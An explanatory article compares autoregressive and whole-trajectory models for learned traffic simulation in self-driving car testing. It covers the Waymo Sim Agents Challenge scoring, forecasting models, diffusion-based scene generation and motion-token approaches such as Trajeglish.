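# Step-by-step and whole-trajectory prediction in learned traffic simulation for self-driving cars

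## What a learned traffic simulator does and how it is scored

Companies that build self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic as well as on public roads. One car in the simulation, the ego vehicle, runs the software under test. In a learned traffic simulator, a model trained on recordings of real driving moves every other vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, which researchers call agents. These models have two basic designs. An autoregressive model generates motion one step at a time, using each output as input for the next step. A fixed-horizon predictor outputs several seconds of motion in one pass.

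Simulation is cheap and fast, and it keeps untested software off the road. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) count safety validation among its most promising uses. This means running the software through many randomly varied traffic situations and measuring how often it fails. The failure rate is of little use if the simulated drivers don't behave like real ones.

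### Replayed traffic and rule-based drivers

The simplest way to simulate traffic is log replay, in which every other road user repeats its recorded movements while new software drives the ego vehicle. This works only as long as the ego vehicle also moves as it did in the recording.

Suppose the recording shows the ego vehicle merging from a slip road well ahead of a hatchback. The new software is more cautious and merges a second later, when the hatchback has almost drawn level. The replayed hatchback holds its recorded speed and drives into the back of the ego vehicle. A human driver would have braked or moved over. Montali and colleagues conclude that replay heavily overstates how aggressive real drivers are, because replayed cars never depart from their route.

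The effect of using replayed traffic, which doesn't react to the ego vehicle, depends on the scenes. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, gave the ego vehicle a new path in 2,636 recorded scenes and replayed everyone else's recorded motion. The ego vehicle and a replayed car collided in 83.46% of the scenes. They had chosen the scenes and paths to create conflict, so this is not an estimate of the everyday rate. *Apollo World* (2026) reports that, in a more ordinary set of runs, using agents that react to the ego vehicle raised the share passing a collision check from 92.32% to 98.94% and removed 86.54% of the collisions seen under replay. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, found that replay inflated the overall collision rate but undercounted the collisions that the ego vehicle caused.

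However, fewer collisions do not prove that the traffic is realistic, because traffic that always gets out of the way would also reduce them. This is the usual complaint about rule-based drivers. The best known of these is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to whatever is ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the simulator looks up each car's lane on the map and IDM moves the car along the centre of that lane. An IDM car brakes every time the ego vehicle merges in front of it, so self-driving software can force its way into tight gaps without crashing. Montali and colleagues call such drivers "overly accommodating and reactive".

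*nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark that replaces IDM traffic with learned traffic, suggests that this is only half right. In one of its examples, an IDM car forces its way through a junction every time, as if the ego vehicle were not there. The two complaints seem compatible, because IDM responds to very little besides what is directly ahead in its lane. It therefore gives way to a car that has cut in but not to one approaching from the side. It also cannot swerve or change lanes. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that rule-based models capture important aggregate patterns of traffic but represent the variety of individual drivers poorly.

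The choice of traffic can change how well the software scores. *nuPlan-R* reports closed-loop driving scores for an ego vehicle that repeats recorded human driving and for one that uses IDM as its planner. On one of the benchmark's two test sets, the human recording scored 75.86 and the IDM planner 72.42 in IDM traffic, compared with 94.25 and 70.75 in learned traffic. The benchmark's makers have an interest in their own traffic model, but a test that scores a human driver barely above a one-line formula is hard to trust.

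### Forecasting, planning and simulation

Most of the methods in learned simulators come from motion forecasting, and simulation and forecasting are easy to confuse. Montali and colleagues distinguish three tasks that all output future motion.

| Task | Output | Goal | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Future positions, headings and velocities of several road users | Accuracy, and coverage of the different things that might happen | Open loop |
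| Planning | A path or control commands for one vehicle | Safety, comfort and progress | Closed loop |
| Simulation | The whole future scene, step by step | The same spread of behaviour as real traffic | Closed loop |

In the merging example, a forecaster inside the ego vehicle estimates where the hatchback might be in three seconds, and a planner then chooses when to merge. The simulator has to generate the hatchback's motion, and keep generating it whatever the planner chooses.

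A good forecaster can therefore be a bad simulator. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give three reasons: simulation runs in closed loop, it needs futures that fit together across the scene, and it has to recover the full spread of behaviour, whereas a forecaster can rely on imitating trajectories. The second reason is the least obvious. A forecaster might correctly predict that the ego vehicle will probably merge and that the hatchback will probably keep its speed. Each prediction is sensible alone, but the two vehicles would crash if both happened together.

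### One merge, run in two ways

A rollout is one simulated future, which the simulator produces by running the model forward from a starting scene. In one rollout the hatchback brakes, in another it changes lanes, and in a third it accelerates to close the gap.

In a rollout, the prediction horizon is how many seconds of motion the model outputs each time the simulator calls it. The update interval is how many of those seconds the simulator carries out before it calls the model again with the updated scene.

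A model with a prediction horizon of 8 seconds can run in open loop or closed loop, depending on the update interval. If the update interval is also 8 seconds, the model fixes the hatchback's whole path before the ego vehicle begins to merge, and nothing the ego vehicle does can change it. This is open loop, because the model never receives the results of its own earlier outputs. If the update interval is half a second, the simulator carries out the first half second of each prediction, discards the rest, and calls the model again, making 16 calls in an 8-second rollout. The hatchback can then start to respond within half a second of the ego vehicle's move. This is closed loop, because the model predicts from scenes that its own earlier outputs helped to create.

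"Open loop" and "closed loop" also describe training. A model is trained in open loop if it is trained only on recorded histories, and in closed loop if it is also trained on scenes that its own outputs helped create. Many models train in open loop and run in closed loop. The form of the model, how often it predicts afresh, and whether it trained on its own outputs are therefore three separate choices. Papers often change two of them at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the results.

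The threshold for calling a simulation closed loop is partly a convention. Montali and colleagues asked that models observe the updated scene ten times a second. The rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page for the 2024 challenge allow one model call per second, with interpolation for the steps in between.

### What "world model" means here

Montali and colleagues describe the simulator's task as building a world model: a probability distribution over the next scene, given the map, the traffic signals and everything that has happened so far. Write s₀ for the recorded starting history, s₁ for the positions and headings of all agents one step later, and c for the map and other fixed context. The probability of a whole rollout of T steps is then a product:

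p(s₁, …, s_T | s₀, c) = p(s₁ | s₀, c) × p(s₂ | s₀, s₁, c) × … × p(s_T | s₀, …, s_T₋₁, c)

To produce a rollout, the simulator draws s₁ from the first factor, plugs it into the second, draws s₂, and so on. It needs a distribution because the hatchback's driver could act in different ways after the same past. A simulator that always returned the most likely response would never test the ego vehicle against the less likely ones.

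The term is also used for models that generate what a car's cameras and lidar (a laser range sensor) would pick up. One example is the Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, which creates photorealistic 3D environments, according to Auganix's *Waymo Launches Generative 3D World Model to Train Self-Driving Cars* (2026). A traffic world model generates only the movement of boxes on a map, and relies on a perception system to turn the sensor data into boxes first.

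### The dataset and the challenge

Most of the experiments relevant to choosing between the two designs use one dataset and one benchmark, both from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains recordings of real traffic with a map of each place. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds at ten frames a second, with 11 frames of history, including the present one, and 80 frames (8 seconds) of future. Montali and colleagues report 486,995 scenes for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. The scenes overlap somewhat because Waymo cut them from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each.

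The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) began in March 2023. Entrants receive the history and the map, and must return 32 different rollouts of the next 8 seconds. Each rollout covers every agent present at the start, up to 128 agents including the ego vehicle. Agents keep a fixed size, and road users who appear later are ignored. The entrant's model also drives the ego vehicle, although the rules require that other driving software could in principle replace it. Entrants upload trajectories but not code, so Waymo has to check by hand whether a simulation ran in closed loop.

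### The realism score

Scoring is difficult because each history has only one recorded future. The hatchback braked in the recording, but a rollout in which it changes lanes may be just as realistic. WOSAC therefore scores a simulator by how probable the recorded future is under the distribution of its 32 simulated ones.

It does so one feature at a time. The 2023 version measures nine:

- four of motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
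- three of interaction: distance to the nearest object, collision, and time to collision (the seconds until an agent would hit the one it is following if both held their speed)
- two of the map: distance to the road edge, and whether the agent left the road

Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, walks through the computation. For the hatchback's speed, 32 rollouts of 80 steps give 2,560 simulated values, which go into a histogram. Suppose the real hatchback was doing 12 metres per second at some moment, and 256 of the simulated values fall into the same bin. The likelihood for that moment is then about 0.1. With p_t for the likelihood at step t, the score for the feature is

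m = exp( (1/T) × Σ log p_t )

which is the geometric mean over the T recorded steps. A small constant added to every bin prevents a single empty bin from sending the result to zero.

The histogram pools all moments together, so a simulated car that brakes two seconds later than the real one loses no points for speed. Montali and colleagues chose this to give agents some freedom in timing. As a side effect, even the recording itself, submitted 32 times, scores 0.722 rather than 1 in the version they report, because the real car's speeds also spread over several bins.

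Collisions and road departures are scored differently, with one yes or no per rollout. If the real hatchback hit nothing and 8 of its 32 simulated versions hit something, its collision likelihood is about 24/32, or 0.75. One of the score's several weaknesses is that a light touch counts as much as a pile-up.

The realism score is the weighted average of the features over all scenes, and higher is better. In 2023, collisions and road departures each had twice the weight of any other feature. Pei and colleagues list the 2025 weights, which favor these two features even more, with 0.25 for each of them, 0.10 each for distance to the nearest object and time to collision, and 0.05 for each remaining feature.

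WOSAC also reports minADE, the minimum average displacement error, a measure taken from forecasting. Each rollout's error is the distance in metres between the simulated and recorded positions, averaged over all steps, and minADE is the smallest of the 32 errors. A simulator can therefore score well with one accurate rollout, even if the other 31 are poor. The challenge uses minADE only to break ties, according to *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). minADE and the realism score can rank models differently. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compared simulators on the 2024 version of the challenge. The learned model BehaviorGPT had a better minADE than SMART (1.41 metres against 1.54), but SMART had the better realism score (0.7511 against 0.7473). SUMO, a long-established rule-based simulator, had a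 realism score of 0.6532 and a minADE of 5.83 metres.

### Four versions of the score

Waymo has repeatedly made large changes to the scoring. The table tracks two entries across these changes: MVTE, which won in 2023, and SMART.

| Version | What changed | MVTE | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 (2023 competition) | Original scoring | 0.5168 | – |
| V1 (December 2023) | More accurate collision and off-road checks | 0.645 | – |
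| 2024 | Smoother speed and acceleration estimates; capsule shapes in place of boxes for collisions; off-road fix for overpasses; recalibrated histogram bins | 0.7302 | 0.7511 |
| 2025 | New traffic-light feature, making ten; time to collision for vehicles only | – | 0.7814 |

The V0 figure comes from *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the winners' own report, and the V1 figure from Montali and colleagues. Both 2024 figures come from Liang. Pei and colleagues retrained SMART at a slightly smaller size for the 2025 figure, so a little of that last rise may come from the change in the model. None of MVTE's rise from 0.5168 to 0.7302 came from better driving.

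Waymo is running no formal challenge in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboards remain open, and its *Sim Agents* page still uses the 2025 version. On that version, the eight published methods that Pei and colleagues compare all score between 0.7814 and 0.7858, a spread of 0.0044. The correction from V0 to V1 changed MVTE's score by about 0.13, roughly thirty times that spread. Scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared, and a realism score quoted without its version is almost useless for judging a model.

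## Predicting a whole trajectory at once

WOSAC requires eight seconds of motion, which forecasting models were already producing when the challenge began. Montali and colleagues observed that most of the 2023 entrants built on an existing forecaster. Two forecasters from 2022 served as templates. At Waymo, Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022) built *Wayformer* from standard transformer parts (the transformer is the type of neural network behind language models). At the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Shi, Jiang and colleagues introduced MTR in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*. MTR topped Waymo's forecasting leaderboards in May 2022.

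### From a scene to 64 candidates

Wayformer handles one agent at a time. For the hatchback in the merging example, it works as follows:

1. It shifts and rotates the scene so that the hatchback sits at the origin.
2. It takes in the last second or so of the hatchback's motion, the motion of up to 64 nearby road users, up to 512 pieces of the road map and up to 32 traffic-light signals.
3. An encoder turns all of this into a set of vectors that summarise the scene.
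4. A decoder starts from 64 learned vectors, or queries. Each query gathers information from the encoded scene and yields one candidate future. This consists of a probability for the candidate and, for every future step, a central position and a spread in each of two directions.

Nayakanti and colleagues used five steps a second, so each eight-second candidate trajectory has 40 steps. Each step has four numbers, and each candidate also has a probability. The model produces 64 candidates for one car in a single pass, or 10,304 numbers. Benchmarks usually accept only six candidates, so a final routine groups those that end close together and averages each group.

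MTR differs mainly in where the queries start. Shi and colleagues grouped the endpoints of recorded trajectories into 64 clusters. The centre of each cluster, which they call an intention point, becomes the starting point for one query. One intention point might lie 40 metres straight ahead and another 15 metres ahead and to the left. The decoder then refines each candidate in several rounds. In each round it predicts a path, collects the pieces of map along it, and uses them to correct the path. A candidate that turns left therefore gets detailed information about the road on the left.

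### The mixture formula and the winner-takes-all loss

Together the candidates form a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, analyse this whole family of models. In slightly simplified notation, the probability density of a future path y is

p(y) = Σₖ pₖ × Πₜ N(yₜ; μₖₜ, σₖₜ)

where pₖ is the probability of candidate k, and N(yₜ; μₖₜ, σₖₜ) is a bell curve for the position at step t, with centre μₖₜ and spread σₖₜ.

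The product over t means that the steps are independent of each other once the candidate is fixed. Sampling each position separately would therefore produce absurd driving. With a spread of one metre, two positions drawn a tenth of a second apart would typically differ by 1.4 metres, which amounts to 14 metres per second of spurious speed. In practice, people use the centres as the path and drop the spread, as Nayakanti and colleagues did for their benchmark results, so all the variety comes from the choice of candidate.

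Training on the formula directly tends to fail, because the candidates collapse into nearly identical paths. Forecasters avoid this with a winner-takes-all loss, which Wu and colleagues trace to MultiPath, a predictor from 2019. For each recorded scene, the training procedure finds the candidate k* whose path is nearest to the recorded one, and minimises

loss = −log pₖ* − Σₜ log N(yₜ; μₖ*ₜ, σₖ*ₜ)

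The first term raises the winner's probability, and the second moves its path closer to the recorded one. The other 63 paths receive no correction from this scene, so they can specialise in something else.

Wu and colleagues show that this is close to k-means clustering, a method that assigns each data point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best path for a candidate is the average of the recorded paths assigned to it.

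Suppose the training data contain 1,000 scenes just like the merge, and that 600 drivers braked and 400 changed lanes. With two candidates, one would be the average braking path, with probability 0.6, and the other the average lane change, with probability 0.4. With 64 candidates, training might produce 54 slightly different braking paths with probability about 0.011 each, and 10 lane changes with probability 0.04 each. If the simulator always used the most probable candidate, the simulated car would change lanes every time, although most drivers braked.

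Wu and colleagues measured how cutting Wayformer's 64 candidates to five affected its error on the Waymo data. Keeping the five most probable gave a minADE of 4.14 metres, merging nearby candidates gave 2.03, and training the model to output only five from the start gave 1.56. But merging also raised the share of cases in which all five candidates ended far from the recording, from 69.5% to 75.7%. For MTR, the three methods gave minADEs of 2.42, 1.53 and 1.48 metres.

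How much this matters in a simulator depends on how the simulator chooses a trajectory. If it samples from all 64 candidates in proportion to their probabilities, the hatchback in the example still brakes 60% of the time, no matter how many candidates training has split the braking across. The splitting causes problems when a simulator first cuts the list to the few most probable candidates, which many do to save computation.

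### What one pass buys

When a model predicts all eight seconds at once, the training loss directly measures its position error at second eight as well as at second one. If a model is trained only to predict the next tenth of a second, the loss doesn't directly measure how far off it will be after the 80 predictions needed to cover the same eight seconds.

A single candidate trajectory also covers a whole manoeuvre, such as a lane change in which the car drifts left, straightens and settles into the new lane. The simulator chooses once and the car follows that trajectory, whereas a step-by-step model has to keep choosing the same manoeuvre at every step.

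Predicting an eight-second trajectory at once takes little computation, because it needs one model call instead of the 80 that a model running at ten steps a second would need. Wayformer saves less in crowded scenes, because it re-centres the scene on each agent and so repeats much of the computation for each one. Nayakanti and colleagues list this among its limitations.

A model that predicts a whole trajectory at once doesn't feed its output back to itself within the prediction horizon. If it puts a car half a metre too far left at second one, its prediction for second two doesn't start from that mistake.

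### Sixty million combinations

Wayformer and MTR make marginal predictions, which list possible futures for each agent regardless of which futures the simulator picks for the others. A joint prediction assigns probabilities to combinations of futures, one for each agent.

A simulator can produce crashes even when its marginal predictions are exactly right. Suppose the ego vehicle merges in 60% of cases and waits in 40%, and the hatchback brakes whenever the ego vehicle merges and holds its speed whenever the ego vehicle waits. The correct marginal prediction for the hatchback is then 60% brake and 40% hold speed. A simulator that samples each vehicle's action independently will combine a merge with a hatchback that holds its speed in 24% of rollouts, although this never happens in the data.

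MTR partly remedies this by predicting a single likely path for every agent in the scene and adding these paths to the input before it decodes the candidates for one agent. The hatchback's candidates then depend on the ego vehicle's likely path, but still not on which of the ego vehicle's candidates the simulator picks.

With six candidate trajectories each, N agents have 6^N possible joint futures. That is 60,466,176 for 10 agents and about 4 × 10⁹⁹ for the 128 agents that a WOSAC scene can contain. Many of these joint futures contain collisions. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair of candidates had an independent 5% chance of colliding, only about a tenth of the combinations would be collision-free.

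Checking pairs takes much less computation than checking combinations. Ten agents with six candidates each have only 1,620 pairs of candidates from different agents. *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* describes MTR+++, a simulator that checks pairs. It measures the smallest distance between the two paths in each pair and marks the pair as compatible if that distance is more than half the sum of the agents' widths. This produces a graph in which each candidate is a node and a line joins each compatible pair. A collision-free future is then a clique, meaning a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, with one node for each of the N agents.

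Finding cliques is hard in general, so MTR+++ searches greedily. It starts with every agent's most probable candidate and stops there if nothing collides. Otherwise it goes through the agents in order, giving each one its most probable candidate that is compatible with all the choices so far. If an agent has no such candidate, the search accepts a set in which at least 95% of the pairs are compatible. For 10 agents, that allows up to two colliding pairs.

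The search improved the realism score only from 0.4743 to 0.4753 on a sample of 287 scenes. The crude collision test may partly explain the small gain. It treats two cars, each 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, as compatible when their centres are 2 metres apart, even if one is directly behind the other and they overlap by more than half their length. The search can also choose only among the candidates that MTR supplies, so it cannot prevent a conflict if none of the hatchback's six candidates leaves room for the ego vehicle.

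The search is deterministic, so a single model would return the same future 32 times. MTR+++ gets its 32 rollouts from 32 versions of the network saved at different stages of training. Another entry from that year, *Collision Avoidance Detour for Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting* (2023), also forecast agents separately and repaired the result afterwards by resampling to avoid collisions and adding random noise.

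### One winner for the whole scene

It is also possible to train a model on joint futures directly. *Scene Transformer* (2021) shows how small the change to the loss can be. The model outputs several numbered futures, each with a path for every agent. Write d(a, k) for the distance between agent a's recorded path and its path in future k. The two losses are then

marginal: Σₐ minₖ d(a, k)

joint: minₖ Σₐ d(a, k)

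The marginal loss picks a winner for each agent, while the joint loss picks one winning future for the whole scene. Suppose the ego vehicle merged in the recording and the hatchback braked, and the model outputs two futures:

| | Ego vehicle | Hatchback | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | merges (error 0.5 m) | holds speed (error 6 m) | 6.5 m |
| Future 2 | waits (error 5 m) | brakes (error 0.5 m) | 5.5 m |

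The marginal loss is only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre, even though Future 1 ends in a crash and the hatchback in Future 2 brakes for no reason. The joint loss is 5.5 metres, so training on it will push the model to put the merge and the braking into the same future. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025), which compares the two families, also describes another approach to joint prediction, in which models compress the scene into a probability distribution and draw whole-scene futures from it.

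Joint-MultiPath++, a 2023 WOSAC entry, applies the simplest form of the numbered-futures idea to simulation. In *Joint-Multipath++ for Simulation Agents*, Wang and Zhen start from MultiPath++, a successor to MultiPath that predicts one agent at a time, and rebuild it to output 32 futures of 80 steps for every agent in one pass. WOSAC requires 32 rollouts, so the futures don't have to be selected or combined. Wang and Zhen trained the model on up to 16 agents per scene and ran it on all 128.

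The report attributes the model's good interaction scores to joint generation. But the loss printed in the report takes the minimum separately for each agent, which makes it the marginal loss. Unless the code differs from the formula, training never rewarded the model for putting compatible paths into the same numbered future. Any consistency between those paths must then come from the encoder, which mixes information between agents. The model's collision score was 0.4198, against 0.4144 for MTR+++, so joint output alone doesn't seem to have helped much.

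The reports on MTR+++ and Joint-MultiPath++ both state that their method placed second in 2023. Joint-MultiPath++ scored higher, but the discrepancy may arise because Montali and colleagues' example of an invalid entry is a program that computes every future step from the recorded history alone.

### Diffusion over the whole scene

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, can also produce joint futures, without a fixed list of candidates. In training, a network learns to remove random noise that has been added to real examples. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over several passes.

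Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SceneDiffuser*, apply this to traffic. They store a scene as a block of numbers with one entry for every agent, time step and feature (position, heading, size and type). With x for the clean block, ε for random noise and s for a noise level between 0 and 1, the noisy version is

z = cos(πs/2) × x + sin(πs/2) × ε

At s = 0 this is the real scene, and at s = 1 it is pure noise. To predict, the model keeps the recorded history free of noise and fills in the future from noise, much as an image editor fills in a missing part of a photograph. Each new sample of noise gives a different future for the whole scene.

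The predicted trajectories are compatible because the network processes all agents together at every denoising step. If the ego vehicle and the hatchback are heading for the same gap in a partly denoised scene, the next step can adjust either trajectory. When Jiang and colleagues removed the layer that passes information between agents, the collision rate rose by 209%.

The drawback is the amount of computation. SceneDiffuser needs 16 passes for one 8-second prediction, so to respond to the ego vehicle every tenth of a second, it would have to repeat all 16 passes 80 times. Jiang and colleagues report that VBD's developers found that even one new prediction per second with VBD, another diffusion simulator, took too much computation for the full WOSAC test set.

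Their answer is to clean up the scene gradually while simulated time advances, which they call amortised diffusion:

1. The model generates a complete 8-second future in 16 passes.
2. The simulator adds noise back, with more noise for later moments. A moment 0.8 seconds ahead gets noise level 0.1, one 4 seconds ahead gets 0.5, and the last gets 1.
3. The model makes one cleaning pass over the whole window. The next tenth of a second is now clean, and the simulator carries it out.
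4. The window moves forward by a tenth of a second, with fresh noise at the far end, and the simulator returns to step 3.

The prediction for the hatchback's next half-second is therefore almost final, while the prediction of its position in six seconds is still rough. Each pass makes the prediction for a given moment a little more definite as that moment approaches, and can still change it if the ego vehicle does something unexpected. The earlier plan carries over from one step to the next.

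Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of running the same model, in a medium and a large size, on the 2024 version of the realism score:

| Way of running | Network passes for 8 seconds | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction, carried out in full | 16 | 0.730 | 0.736 |
| New prediction every 0.1 seconds | 1,280 | 0.492 | – |
| Amortised | 96 | 0.673 | 0.703 |

Amortised diffusion performs far better than predicting afresh at every step, and takes about a thirteenth of the computation. But the version with the best score can't react to anything, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a valid WOSAC entry. Trajeglish, a step-by-step model, scored 0.735 in the same comparison while running in closed loop, and Jiang and colleagues concede that SceneDiffuser does not beat the best autoregressive models. SceneDiffuser also had some advantage from receiving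 the recorded information about when each agent would be visible.

That last point limits SceneDiffuser to the length of the recording. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by predicting each agent's position and whether it is present at each step. Cars can then enter and leave the scene, or disappear behind a bus and reappear. The model also generates traffic lights. It trains on the usual 9.1-second clips but runs for whole trips, on maps that Waymo extended to a kilometre around the route. Tan and colleagues also identify a weakness of the original that matters for testing. Because one model generated both the ego vehicle and the traffic around it, the two could coordinate unrealistically. The hatchback, for example, might make room for a merge before its driver could have known about it.

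*World Motion Models* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of uneven noise further by giving every object its own noise level at every time step during training. The model uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from clean data to noise and then follows it backwards. After training, a user can mark any part of a scene as known and have the model fill in the rest, whether that is the future, the past or the path of one object. Lei and colleagues tested the model on robotics and 3D vision, so its value for traffic is still unknown.

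### When the prediction runs out

Trips last longer than eight seconds, so when the horizon ends, the simulator has to call the model again with the model's own output as input. This turns a fixed-horizon predictor into an autoregressive model with very long steps. MTR+++ does this before the horizon ends. It carries out two seconds of each prediction and then feeds the last 1.1 seconds of that motion back in as history, so an 8-second rollout takes four calls.

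The advantage of planning a manoeuvre as a unit lasts only until the next call, which interrupts whatever the agents were doing. MTR+++ passes the hatchback's recent motion to the new call, but not the candidate chosen last time. If the hatchback is halfway through a lane change, the new list of candidates may include both finishing the change and returning to the old lane, and the simulator may pick either.

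The scene can also depart from the prediction long before the horizon ends, such as when the ego vehicle gives up on its merge after one second. A shorter update interval lets the hatchback respond. In *Beyond Self-Play*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run a modified Wayformer with an update interval of one step, because predictions tend to drift over long stretches without an update. But Jiang and colleagues warn that discarding the rest of the plan at every step makes successive plans inconsistent and lets errors build up. Both concerns can hold, because an old plan no longer matches the other cars and a new one may not match what the car itself was just doing.

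## Generating traffic one step at a time

An autoregressive model predicts each short step from the history so far, so it has no long plan to keep or discard. If a car is halfway through a lane change, its last few steps are part of the input and make finishing the change more probable than turning back.

### The chain rule across time and agents

A traffic world model is a product of one factor per time step, and each of those factors splits again into one factor per agent. With sₜⁱ for the state of agent i at step t,

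p(s₁, …, s_T | s₀, c) = Πₜ Πᵢ p(sₜⁱ | s₀, …, sₜ₋₁, sₜ¹, …, sₜⁱ⁻¹, c)

Each factor is a distribution over one agent's next state, given the whole past and the moves of the agents earlier in this step's order.

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every joint distribution and every order of agents. In the hatchback example, the ego vehicle merges with probability 0.6, and the hatchback then brakes with probability 1. Starting with the hatchback gives the same joint distribution. The factorisation therefore adds no expressive power, so a one-pass model of joint futures could in principle represent the same traffic.

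The two approaches work very differently in practice, though. An agent with 384 possible moves at each step has about 10²⁰⁶ possible paths over 80 steps, but a step-by-step network only has to output 384 probabilities at a time. To generate a scene, the simulator samples from each factor in order and doesn't have to search for compatible paths afterwards. It can also overwrite any sample, so if the driving software under test moves the ego vehicle somewhere unexpected, the simulator enters that position in the history and continues. A one-pass model of joint futures also implies some response by the hatchback, but that response is harder to extract. The simulator would need to find a sampled future in which the ego vehicle moved just as the software moved it, and there may be none among 32 samples.

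Many models simplify the formula by letting all agents move at once, so that each agent's next state depends only on earlier steps. This limits the joint behavior a model can represent, but only slightly if the steps are short. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) justify the half-second steps in *MotionLM*, a step-by-step forecaster from Waymo, by noting that alert drivers need at least 500 milliseconds to release the accelerator after a car ahead brakes. With eight-second steps, the same assumption would turn the model into a marginal forecaster, which can predict impossible combinations such as one car merging while another doesn't brake.

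### A vocabulary of 384 movements

*Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023), from NVIDIA, was the first WOSAC entry to treat traffic the way language models treat text. It replaced continuous motion with motion tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of short movements. Each token is a change in an agent's position and heading over a tenth of a second, relative to its current position and heading. The same token can therefore describe a car heading north in one city and a car heading west in another.

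They chose the list with a procedure they call k-disks:

1. Collect a large number of tenth-of-a-second movements from the recordings.
2. Pick one at random and add it to the list.
3. Delete every movement within 3.5 centimetres of it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list has 384 entries.

The distance between two boxes is the average gap between their matching corners, so it reflects differences in both heading and position. Step 3 keeps the list from filling up with near-copies of the most common movements, such as standing still.

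Rewriting recorded paths in these 384 tokens introduced an average error of 1.18 centimetres. Choosing the same number of tokens by k-means gave an error of 6.13 centimetres, partly because k-means ignored heading, and an even grid over position and heading gave 14.09. Using 512 tokens would have reduced the error only to 1.02 centimetres, and Philion and colleagues found that 384 were enough to avoid creating false collisions.

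### Tokenising a path by hand

Suppose the list has only three tokens, which move a car forward by 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 metres, and the recorded hatchback travels at a steady 11.4 metres per second, or 1.14 metres per step. The obvious method rounds each step to the nearest token, which is always 1.1. The tokenised car then falls 4 centimetres further behind the real one at every step, and after eight seconds it is 3.2 metres behind.

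Trajeglish instead measures each step from where the previous token left the car:

| Step | Recorded position | Move needed | Token | Tokenised position | Error | Error if each step is rounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 m | 1.14 m | 1.1 | 1.1 m | −4 cm | −4 cm |
| 2 | 2.28 m | 1.18 m | 1.2 | 2.3 m | +2 cm | −8 cm |
| 3 | 3.42 m | 1.12 m | 1.1 | 3.4 m | −2 cm | −12 cm |
| 4 | 4.56 m | 1.16 m | 1.2 | 4.6 m | +4 cm | −16 cm |
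| 5 | 5.70 m | 1.10 m | 1.1 | 5.7 m | 0 cm | −20 cm |

The position error now stays small however long the path is, but the tokenised car alternates between 11 and 12 metres per second while the real one moves at a constant speed. A finer list reduces this jitter but can't remove it.

This jitter may explain why Trajeglish scored lower than several 2023 entries on the speed and acceleration features. To test this, Philion and colleagues trained a small extra network to recover the original headings from the tokens. The network raised the motion-feature score from 0.3963 to 0.4065 on the validation scenes, still below the 0.4202 that MVTE, the 2023 winner, reached on the test scenes. Rounding therefore seems to explain only part of the low score.

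### Training on the recorded past

Trajeglish has an encoder for the map and the agents' starting positions, and a decoder for the tokens. The tokens form one sequence, with every agent's token for the first step, then every agent's token for the second, and so on. For the benchmark, Philion and colleagues trained the model on up to 24 agents and 32 steps at a time, or at most 768 tokens.

A causal mask prevents each place in this sequence from using information from later places. The network can therefore predict all 768 tokens in a single pass without any prediction depending on the token it is meant to match. The training loss for each token is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded token. By the chain rule, these losses sum to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole recorded scene.

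The loss also lets the network learn both braking and changing lanes without a winner-takes-all rule. If 600 recorded drivers braked and 400 changed lanes, and a different token starts each manoeuvre, the average loss is lowest when the network gives the braking token a probability of 0.6 and the lane-change token 0.4. The tokens are fixed, so training cannot make most of them represent the same manoeuvre.

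All of this depends on teacher forcing, where the history fed to the network during training comes from the recording instead of the network's own predictions. Without it, the network would have to generate step 1 before it could train on step 2, and training would be as slow as simulation. But teacher forcing also means the model never trains on the slightly wrong histories it will produce when it runs. Philion and colleagues partly protect against this by adding some noise to the input tokens.

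### Sampling one agent after another

In each tenth of a second, Trajeglish samples a token for each agent's move, starting with the ego vehicle. It samples the next agent's token from a distribution that already takes the ego vehicle's new move into account, then continues through the other agents. Simulating eight seconds of a scene with 128 agents takes 10,240 samples. The model handles only 24 agents at once, so Philion and colleagues split larger scenes into overlapping groups and put agents that have already moved first in each group.

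Philion and colleagues let simulated drivers respond to each other within a tenth of a second, which no human can do. They note that this dependence is generally weak, but that the recordings leave out eye contact and turn signals, which can make two drivers move in a coordinated way. When they blocked the network from using moves made in the same step, simulated vehicles collided more often. The difference was clearest in rollouts that started from a single recorded moment.

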